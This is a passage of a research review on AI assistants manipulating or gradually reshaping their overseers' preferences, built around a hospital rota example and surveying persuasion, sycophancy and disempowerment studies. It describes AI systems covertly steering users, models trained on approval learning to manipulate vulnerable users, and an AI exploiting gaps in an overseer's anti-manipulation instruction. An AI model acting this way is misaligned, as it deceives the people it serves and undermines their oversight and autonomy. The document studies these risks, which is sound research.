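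The penalty could also stop an AI from protecting its overseer. Suppose a software company is about to run a campaign that would turn the manager against manual rotas. The campaign would succeed if the assistant did nothing, so warning her would move her values away from the baseline and incur a penalty. In an extreme case, the assistant might score better by manipulating her on the company's behalf. Harms accepted this criticism and suggested comparing her values only with what they would be if the AI paused for a moment. The pause would be too short for the campaign to work, so the assistant could help her resist it. However, each comparison would start from her values at that point, so a gradual change would incur only a small penalty at each step.

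Harms has since abandoned the whole formula because of a separate mistake in how it measured power. The mistake meant that an AI could score well by ruining the world whenever its overseer's orders matched her values.

### Is there a line between counsel and manipulation?

A more basic problem with Harms's penalty is that true information also changes what people want. Byrnes (2026) raises this objection in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* and argues that no known definition separates good counsel from manipulation.

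Harms replied that he meant to protect only what people want for its own sake. In his view, an AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, because this changes only her plans. It should not change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes conceded that he might have overstated the problem, but he still doesn't know how to give such an abstract goal to the kind of AI he studies, which would work somewhat like a human brain.

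Under Harms's distinction, the rota assistant could tell the manager that one nurse was working every weekend. It could not describe the effect on the nurse's family so vividly that the manager came to care more about fairness. Many people would call such a description good counsel, so the distinction reduces the penalty's drawbacks but doesn't remove them.

Byrnes thinks the problem starts with our ordinary idea of manipulation. If Bob deceives Ahmed into pressing a button, we trace the action back to Bob's will and not to Ahmed's. This assumes that a person's will has no prior causes. But even our deepest desires depend on our biology and surroundings, and an AI that understood people well enough could predict how those desires would respond to whatever it said. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't. He worries that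 an AI with its own aims would do the same, gradually changing what people accept while classifying everything it said as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers several other definitions. An AI might count as giving counsel if it moves people towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection, which is another full-information test. He doesn't know how to train an AI to do this, and he is unsure that such reflection has a definite result. Counsel could also mean giving people information without trying to affect what they end up wanting. He finds this attractive, but thinks people will need AI systems that work hard to make them understand difficult truths, and that beliefs can't be neatly separated from desires. Relying on people's own sense of which conversations are good would fail if an AI could slowly change that sense. Checking whether people approve afterwards wouldn't reveal successful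 brainwashing either.

Byrnes presents his conclusion as a guess and has not proved that a definition is impossible. Several people who commented on his essay thought he was too pessimistic. One pointed out that deception can be defined without mentioning free will: one party says something false or incomplete, and the other forms a false belief and then acts in a way that serves the first party's aims. This definition would cover an assistant that lied about how long rotas take, but not one that changed the manager's tastes without misleading her.

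Another suggested that an AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence without trying to affect what they conclude from it. This seems the most practical reply. The rota assistant would make sure the manager understood what both options involved and leave the decision to her. Like Dworkin's test, this protects her ability to reflect and doesn't favour a particular result. But the assistant would still have to choose which evidence to explain. If it told her only about the four hours a rota takes, it could sway her decision even if she fully understood that fact.

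Other commenters discussed whether an overseer could solve the problem with an instruction. One argued that she could tell an obedient AI not to do anything she would consider manipulative, and to report anything she might object to. If it did both honestly and she still came to want a future full of pink ponies, the commenter reasoned, she must really like them. Another replied that an AI that wanted ponies for its own reasons could influence which questions she thought to ask. It could also find methods that she wouldn't consider manipulative at the time, but would have if someone had described the situation to her beforehand.

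The answer seems to depend on the AI's other goals. The assistant in version 4 might exploit gaps in the manager's standards because its training rewarded her approval, but an assistant that gains nothing from her indifference has no reason to look for them. The instruction would also do little in version 1, because she and the assistant might both fail to notice what was happening to her.

Another proposal tries to fix the test of whether the person endorses the outcome at the end. As one commenter understood it, the idea comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. The AI would consider what the person would think after each action it could take, then let all of these possible future versions of the person judge each action. Suppose an AI could show someone an irresistible advertisement for paperclips. She would love the resulting world full of paperclips, but most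 of the people she might otherwise have become would reject it. This resembles Howard's comparison, except that the future versions of the person vote on each other's outcomes.

In the rota example, the result depends on how many alternatives the assistant has. Suppose it has ten options, only one of which reshapes the manager's wishes. Nine of the possible later managers score reshaping at −2 and one scores it at +5. The average is −1.3, so the assistant should not reshape the manager's wishes. With only two options, the average is +1.5, so it should. Someone therefore has to decide which options to count and how much weight to give each possible manager. The commenter lists both decisions among the proposal's known difficulties.

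## Experiments on lost options and on influence by AI

The models in the last section assume that an AI's actions can change what a person wants, and version 1 of the rota example assumes that losing an option can too. Psychologists have studied something close to the second assumption since the 1950s. Experiments on AI systems are much newer. Most of them measure opinions, such as whether the state should pay everyone a basic income, and these are rather different from the manager's wish to draw up rotas.

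### Turning something down

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate some household articles, let each choose one of two to keep, and then asked them to rate the articles again. On average, the students rated the article they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Psychologists call this widening gap "spreading". They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of thinking well of something one has just turned down. Elster compared sour grapes to this mechanism. Later researchers found the same pattern with other goods, and even in four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

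In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen raised the main objection, which is that the design can produce spreading even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a student likes a toaster at 7.4 and a lamp at 6.6, and rates both of them 7. If she has to choose, she will probably take the toaster. The next time she rates them, she may well give the toaster 8 and the lamp 6. Her choice revealed a difference that her first ratings had missed, without changing her preferences.

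Chen and Risen tested this by having people rate the items twice before they chose. The ratings still spread in the direction of the later choice, which could not have caused the spread. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) then simulated an experiment 10,000 times with participants whose true preferences never changed. They got the pattern that dissonance theory predicts, including more spreading after difficult choices than after easy ones.

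Alós-Ferrer and Shi criticized this objection in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showing that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated. They also pointed out that spreading occurs even when people choose blind, when their choice can't reveal what they already preferred. In another type of experiment, researchers secretly swap the item a person has chosen for the one she rejected. Many people don't notice, and later tend to prefer the item they wrongly believe they chose.

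Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled the studies that avoid the artefact and found that choosing changes preferences. But the experiment in *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, which asked people to compare the items directly, found no change. Choosing probably changes preferences somewhat, but the older experiments can't show by how much because their results include the artefact.

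It is also unclear how long the change lasts. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early study in which people briefly regretted their choice of job, then came to prefer it more, and after 90 minutes their preferences had returned to their original level. But PsyPost reports an experiment with holiday destinations in which the change lasted at least three years. That change occurred when people chose for themselves, but not when a computer told them what to choose.

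The manager in version 1 chose to hand over the rotas, and that choice alone might have made her like the assistant a little more and the task a little less. But she didn't choose to lose the manual system. Most of these experiments use pairs of items that people like about equally, whereas she cared about drawing up rotas. According to the review of this research in *Constructive Alignment*, choosing changes preferences most often when they were already weak or uncertain. The free-choice experiments are therefore poor evidence that a strong desire would fade.

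### Failing, and being forbidden

Aesop's fox tried to get the grapes and failed, which is different from turning them down. Hallgeir Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent (2020) studied this kind of failure in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, which reports six experiments with about 1,300 people. They gave people a practice test and told some of them, chosen at random, that they had done badly. Those people expected less happiness from a top score in a later round than the others did. When people then received a top score, those who had been told they did badly were about as happy as the rest.

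This is good evidence of something like sour grapes, because failure was randomly assigned. However, the experiments mainly measured how happy people expected success to make them. By Elster's distinction, a person who wrongly expects little pleasure from success has a false belief, and may still want pleasure as much as before. The manager could likewise wrongly assume that she would no longer enjoy a task she hasn't done for a year.

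People don't always adapt to losing an option. Ten years after his free-choice experiment, Brehm proposed that people often want an option *more* when someone threatens to take it away, which he called reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggested that the response depends on how certain the restriction is. Compared with a comparison group, people who read that speed limits would definitely be lowered were more favourable to the change, while those who read that the plan might still fall through were more hostile to it.

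By this account, the manager would probably object if the hospital announced that it was thinking of dropping manual rotas. In version 1, the hospital makes no announcement. By the time she could find out, the option has gone, which is when people are most inclined to accept a restriction. But a reader who comes to terms with a lower speed limit knows about it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people also adapt to losses that nobody has pointed out to them.

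### How much answers change anyway

To tell whether an experiment changed someone's preference, we need to know how often such preferences change by themselves. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six of these choices for each person over three to five sessions within about two weeks, shuffling the details so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions gave inconsistent answers to the same case 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent when the considerations were evenly balanced.

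Some of this was noise, from tiredness or lapses of attention. But some people seemed to change how they decided, for instance by considering fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that such a change could reflect better judgement or fatigue, and that it's impossible to tell which from a record of choices alone.

If managers were equally inconsistent, a hospital that asked 100 of them the same question twice might find that up to 20 changed their answers, even with no assistant involved. It would therefore need a comparison group and would have to ask each manager more than twice.

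A person may also have had no preference before being asked for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise this problem about the ratings that developers use to train AI models. People will rate a routine greeting if asked, although they have no view about it. They may also make up a preference on the spot, or misunderstand the question. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The average rating moved by 13 points out of 100.

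Someone who gives inconsistent answers may still have a weak preference. But Ghafouri and colleagues list some signs of a real preference that would be useful in the rota example. A real preference stays much the same over time and when the question is reworded, fits with related attitudes, and predicts what the person does. If the manager says in March that she doesn't care about rotas and in April that she would love to do one, her March answer is a poor basis for concluding that she has lost autonomy.

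### AI systems that researchers told to persuade

AI systems can change people's stated opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, in two experiments with 19,145 people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had volunteers rate a British policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The AI systems moved ratings by about 14 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with about 8 points for champion debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours.

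The AI's advantage came largely from how much it wrote. It produced nearly 300 words per message almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 50. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

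When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment, the AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to charity, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied moral judgements, which are somewhat closer to what a person cares about than opinions about policy are. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, on a scale from 1 to 9, and had a chatbot try to change their judgements. When someone had condemned an act strongly, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later.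 Mild judgements became stricter, rising from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 after two weeks, though only about half the participants had given any ratings low enough to be included.

Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle without any persuasion, and this chatbot always pushed them in that direction. The comparison conversations covered acts that people had already rated near the middle, so they wouldn't have shown the same drift. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but the experiment is small. They also infer that people were unaware of the influence, since participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. This is indirect evidence at best.

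The manager lost interest, so an experiment on weakening attitudes is also relevant. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. It lowered their confidence in those views for up to 21 days but didn't raise it. People can become less sure that a policy is right and still care about it. But if what people care about shifts in the same asymmetric way, it would be easier to make them indifferent than enthusiastic.

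None of these effects is automatically a loss of autonomy. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. Someone who changes her mind after an open argument passes most of the historical tests.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and could move belief substantially in both directions. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. This safeguard might be less effective in version 4, where the assistant can steer without saying anything false.

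### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a set topic with a system that argues one side of it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions more like ordinary use. They built a general-purpose chatbot that 3,160 people used for their own purposes, and paid them for regular use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally.

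Eight weeks of the covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. For comparison, some of the users who had been talking to an unmodified chatbot then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. If the question had been a yes-or-no vote, the covert campaign would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by about 21. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the 0.034 effect on the full scale was just about detectable.

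One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. The mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities had more than twice as many conversations in which it tried to persuade them as users whose habits gave it few, but they were no more persuaded. However, they averaged fewer than two such conversations each, so this is weak evidence about the effect of dozens.

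Users who received the covert instruction were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased or was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, despite the large effects found in them. The results of Velez and colleagues suggest why. They are also reassuring about autonomy in one respect, because the chatbot had a much larger effect in the conversation where it argued openly.

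The rota assistant is in a better position to persuade than their chatbot, which had to wait for its subject to come up, whereas the manager consults the assistant about rotas every month. A smaller experiment in the same project is closer to the assistant's situation. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave either a balanced account or, without saying so, a favourable one. The favourable account moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. One-sided framing can therefore have some effect when the task raises the subject, as it does in version 4. But again the effect was on an opinion, and the researchers had told the chatbot to create it.

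### Assistants that agree with their users

An assistant may influence people without being told to. Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter their users and agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a less agreeable AI. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about a point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better. The researchers measured these effects straight after the conversation, so the effects may not have lasted. The experiment also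 did not include people who thought about the conflict without an AI.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used no AI. People usually prefer to discuss such matters with friends and family rather than with an AI, but this preference was weaker in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points out of 7. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people.

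Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a change in what people want. The AI was told to affirm users' views, but it was not told to draw them away from their friends. The change in whom they wanted to turn to was a side effect of conversations they enjoyed. The effect was small, however, and the trial ended after three weeks.

In another of their experiments, people who had talked once with a sycophantic AI were more likely to feel that they had already discussed the matter enough, and they expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort. So an agreeable assistant might make the manager less inclined to check her attitude by talking to a colleague, whose independent opinion she needs.

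Agreeable advice doesn't always push people further in the direction they were already leaning. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, consulted an AI or didn't, and then decided. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the AI. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected these people to move apart.

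The most likely explanation is that the AI also gave people useful information, and that they took its flattery into account. When a question had a right answer, using the AI made people more accurate. An even more sycophantic version made people's views converge less, but still didn't push them further apart.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a worse result. A popular chatbot with its default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The effect of agreement may depend on whether the AI has anything to add. If the manager asks whether she should care about rotas, no fact settles the matter, and an assistant that mostly agrees with her could leave her surer of what she already thinks. This is only a possibility, because Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between objective decisions and those that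 depended on personal preferences.

An AI's memory of its user may have effects of its own. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. Some of the models drew on earlier conversations or on a questionnaire. People who used these personalised models differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information.

### Training on users' approval

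In version 4, developers trained the assistant on the manager's approval, and it learned to steer her as a result. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can produce this kind of behaviour, at least with simulated users. They used other language models to play people asking for help, and trained a chatbot to earn good ratings from them. Some simulated users would reward harmful behaviour, such as encouraging them to start taking a drug again.

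The chatbot learned to give these users what they rewarded. Even when they made up only 2% of users, it learned to recognise them and behave badly towards them while treating everyone else normally, so an average score across all users could look fine. Using another model to filter out the worst examples during training sometimes helped, but it could also lead the chatbot to manipulate users more subtly.

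The experiment was about what a model learns, and simulated users can't show how real people's desires would change. The researchers also designed these users to be susceptible to manipulation, and real users might give manipulation lower ratings.

Later experiments suggest that people do reward AIs for agreeing with them, up to a point. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered a model less useful and less enjoyable when it was more sycophantic than typical models. They also compared 102 other models and saw no trend towards greater sycophancy.

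These results make the first half of version 4 plausible, since an assistant that learns from approval has some reason to tell the manager what she likes to hear. The second half also requires that the assistant's framing be strong enough to make her care less about rotas, and that her approval then become easier to win. None of these experiments trained a model on real people's approval and then measured what those people came to want.

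### An experiment on unnoticed adjustment

Version 1 is even further from the existing experiments. The table shows what the AI systems had to do in the main experiments and how long the researchers followed the effects.

| Experiment | What researchers told the AI to do | What they measured | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | persuade | opinions on policy | 5–10 months later |
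| Velez and colleagues | persuade without being noticed | opinion on basic income | end of the eight weeks |
| Teng and colleagues | change moral judgements | how immoral an act is | two weeks later |
| Cheng and colleagues | affirm what the user did | sense of being right, willingness to make amends | same session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | affirm the user's views | whom people turn to for advice | end of the three weeks |
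| Conlon and Schwardmann | advise, or advise more sycophantically | decisions | same session |

No option in these experiments disappeared because an assistant was doing what its user asked. A suitable experiment would randomly assign managers to three groups and give them all the same obedient assistant. In the first group, the hospital would keep the manual system working. In the second, the system would gradually become unusable as the assistant took over, and nobody would mention it. The third group would also lose the system, but would get a warning while they could still prevent this.

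All three groups would learn what it is like to use the assistant, so learning alone shouldn't make their attitudes differ. If interest in rotas fell more among managers who lost the option without warning than among those who kept it, losing the option would be the likely reason. Comparing the unwarned managers with those who got a warning would show whether noticing the loss matters. The researchers would also have to check that the assistant had followed its instructions and described both methods fairly in its messages.

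The researchers would need to find out separately whether the managers miss the task, whether they think they ought to be doing it, and whether they would choose to do it, rather than just asking whether they mind. To test the last of these, they would need to offer a real choice, such as whether to give up a free afternoon to draw up next month's rota. They would also have to ask several times before the experiment began, to find out how much each manager's answers vary anyway.

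Suppose 15% of managers who kept the option lost interest, compared with 25% of managers who lost the option without warning. The researchers would need about 250 managers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if several worked in the same hospital. The experiment would probably have to last at least a year, because the manual system has to decay at a realistic pace.

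The researchers could ask the managers why they had lost interest, to find out whether they had noticed the cause. If those who lost the option gave the same reasons as those who kept it, for example that rotas are dull, the first group was probably unaware of what had made the difference. The hospital could then restore the manual system for everyone. If the managers' interest came back, that would be a sign of adaptation by Elster's test. Testing their skills at the start and end would help show whether those who stayed uninterested were merely out of practice.

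The researchers couldn't explain all this to the managers beforehand without drawing attention to what was supposed to go unnoticed. They could ask for consent to a study of scheduling software and explain the rest afterwards. That would also provide evidence, because once a manager knew how the option had disappeared, they could ask whether she still stood by her indifference and compare her answer with what she had wanted at the start.

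## Studies of how people use deployed assistants

An experiment like that would be slow, but AI developers already have records of millions of conversations that people had for their own reasons. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that people were handing over their value judgements and decisions. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so they had access to data that outside researchers rarely get.

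### Sorting 1.5 million conversations

The sample was drawn at random from consumers' conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small AI model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, which left 110,233. A larger model then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

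The results are rough estimates. In a check on 50 conversations, the larger model's rating matched a human's 74% of the time and was within one step of it 96% of the time. In another check, the small model discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger one rated moderate or severe.

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, or her value judgements or actions don't fit her own values. A conversation rarely shows what someone's values are, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", which is whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. For example, a conversation could distort a user's value judgements if she keeps asking Claude whether she is a good person, or her actions if she asks what to text her partner, sends Claude's answer and comes back for the next message.

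In an example from the instructions to the larger model, Claude is applying a user's values if it recommends a job because she said she values stability. Recommending the job because it pays better counts as potential distortion unless she has said that money should come first, since Claude would otherwise be assuming that priority. Any values a user states therefore count as her own, however she came by them.

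Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| What the AI might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| actions and decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| beliefs about the facts | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were moderate or severe on at least one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software.

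These are shares of conversations, and the share of users affected could be very different. Suppose every user has five conversations a day. If the severe cases involving value judgements were spread at random, about 58% of users would have at least one in a year. If they all came from people who hand over their judgement in every conversation, only 1 user in 2,100 would be affected. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they can't tell which scenario is more accurate.

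### Ratings and regret

In more than 500,000 interactions with Claude that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions. Such interactions also became more common over the period, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the cause was a change in Claude, in its users, or in the mix of users who leave ratings.

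A few people did express regret. Some sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of the main sample, or about 270 conversations. Users rated such conversations well below average, as one would expect, since regret was one of the signs that the classifier looked for. People who had taken on false beliefs mostly kept them and rated those conversations highly.

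In the main sample, the researchers found no clear case of someone whose value judgements had actually become distorted. They warn against reading much into this, because their method can detect such a change only if the person notices it and mentions it in the same conversation.

The ratings support part of version 4, since a developer who trained a model directly on thumbs-up ratings might reward it for taking over people's judgement. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people will like. They had it pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. Its picks were about as disempowering as answers chosen at random. Ordinary training may therefore do little to encourage or prevent this behaviour.

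### Does delegation wear away skill?

Relying heavily on AI may make people less skilled, or less skilled people may rely on it more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with the option of asking a simulated AI for help, and later without it. Those who had asked for help did worse afterwards, but people who find puzzles hard probably ask for more help and might have done worse anyway. Skill was more closely related to how much people kept reasoning for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

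Randomised trials avoid this problem. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people worked with an assistant for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it without warning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that they solved 57% of the fraction problems in the test, compared with 73% for people who had never had an assistant. Those who lost the assistant also gave up on more problems. The assistant caused these differences, but people are very unlikely to forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, and some of the drop may have been due to annoyance at losing the help.

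The evidence on longer periods is mostly observational. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopists at several centres. After some months of routinely working with AI, the colonoscopists found fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in procedures they did without it than they had before they started using it. Because the study compares results before and after, it doesn't depend on which doctors chose to use AI. But something else could have changed over the same months, such as which patients had the AI-assisted procedure.

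People may also lose one part of a skill and keep another. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that after people had used AI to help them judge news, they were worse at spotting fake items without help but no worse at recognising real ones. Similarly, a manager might still recognise a good rota but miss an unfair one.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models mathematically how such losses could build up. People delegate more when the AI outperforms them, and they lose skill when they don't practise. The model has two stable outcomes, which are high skill with little delegation and low skill with heavy delegation. Two managers who start out almost equally good at rotas could therefore end up with very different levels of skill.

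Sharma and colleagues point out that losing a skill isn't always disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants if she has GPS. The manager's loss matters more if she needs the skill to tell whether a rota is fair, or if she might one day want to do the task herself again.

### Do people still want the work?

The best evidence on this question comes from a study designed to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers (METR, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked programmers to submit tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. More programmers than in its previous study declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on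 which METR had forbidden AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

These programmers had written code by hand for years, and many now avoided doing so. But METR thinks this was mainly because they expected AI to save them a lot of time, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. A programmer who refuses to spend 20 hours on something that AI could finish in two may love programming as much as ever. She could also be wrong about how much time AI would save. In METR's earlier study, tasks took 19% longer with AI, though METR believes that newer tools probably do save time.

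Interviews give a better idea of how people feel about delegating. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews, and observation at home and at work. Most said AI had made them more capable, and many also worried about losing abilities. One woman, who used the time she saved for two-hour lunches with colleagues, said, "I want to improve myself and not become too reliant." Few of those who worried planned to use AI less. The study recruited only daily users, so it would have missed anyone who had disliked the effects and stopped.

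In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults associated dependence on AI with habit, delegation, and a loss of ability and confidence. One also felt pressure to move faster, which made hours of unaided work not worth the time. The participant could openly defend that reason for using AI, though habit may also have contributed.

Anthropic (2026) linked survey answers to usage records and found that the people who delegated most fully to Claude were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, their job security and the meaning of their work. Delegating may have made them optimistic, or optimistic people may delegate more.

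### The preference-inversion hypothesis

Margondai and colleagues predict that some people will come to experience their dependence on AI as a preference. They call this "preference inversion", and it requires three things at once:

1. The person prefers to go on delegating the task.
2. She can no longer do it unaided to a set standard.
3. She discounts or denies the loss.

A person shows preference inversion if she prefers to delegate a task, can no longer do it herself, and does not know what she has given up. If she can still do the task, or knows what she has given up, her choice is called rational delegation. The programmers in METR's study meet the first condition, and some of the colonoscopists may meet the second. The worried users in Beacock and colleagues' study do not meet the third. None of these studies measured all three conditions in the same people, so preference inversion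 remains a hypothesis.

It could also be much rarer than dependence in general. Suppose that after a year 100 managers prefer to leave rotas to the assistant, but 60 can still draw one up and another 30 readily admit that they can't and regret it. Only the remaining 10 meet all three conditions.

The third condition is open to the objection Barnes raised about disabled people's testimony. Saying that someone "discounts" a loss assumes the loss was serious. A sailor who can't navigate by the stars and doesn't care might meet all three conditions, but few people would think he had a problem. Researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by testing only whether people know what they have lost. For example, they could ask the manager to predict how well she would fill in a blank month, then give her one.

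The three conditions also leave out how the preference arose. The manager in version 2, who found rotas dull, could meet all three if she later got out of practice without realising it. The assistant had steered the manager in version 4, but she would not meet them if she could still draw up a good rota.

Margondai and colleagues propose following matched groups of people who do and don't use AI, and testing everyone without it at intervals. They expect each person's skill to hold up for a while and then drop sharply, whereas ordinary forgetting would be gradual. Researchers would have to examine each person's results, because averages could hide the drops. If three managers suddenly lost the skill in months 3, 6 and 9, their average would fall in steps and the decline would look much more gradual.

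That experiment tests the theory's claim about skill. To test preference inversion, researchers would also have to record how much people wanted to do the task, starting before they got the assistant. The results would support the hypothesis if interest fell only after skill did and came back when people retrained. If interest fell while people were still good at the task, boredom or steering would be a more likely cause. If people lost the skill but still wanted to do the task, that would count against the hypothesis.

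### What a transcript leaves out

A transcript starts with a user's request, so it rarely shows what she wanted a year earlier. Without that record, researchers can't apply Christman's original test, which asks whether she would have resisted the change in her desires.

Transcripts don't reveal what a user would have wanted without the assistant. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) classified about 6% of a large sample of conversations as requests for personal guidance. In 22% of cases, people mentioned also looking for help elsewhere. But Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

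It is even harder to tell whether a request for direction is autonomous. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not in itself a problem, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. Two people might both ask Claude to tell them what to do about a pension. One has compared her options and decided that Claude knows more than she does. The other used to make such decisions confidently, but has stopped trusting herself after months of asking. Their transcripts could be identical. Colburn allows that even a request to be steered can be autonomous if the person openly chose it.

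Anthropic's summary describes users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement, because they usually ask for direction and seldom argue with the answer. This is a fair description of single conversations, but it doesn't show whether earlier conversations had made users more inclined to ask.

### From ordinary users to overseers

Most of the worrying conversations in Sharma and colleagues' sample were about partners, families and health. The rota assistant would hardly have appeared in their results, because the classifier rates help with scheduling as "none" unless the choices involve values. The low rates for technical work are therefore weak evidence that overseers are safe, since in version 1 every conversation could look harmless while the manager's old system broke down.

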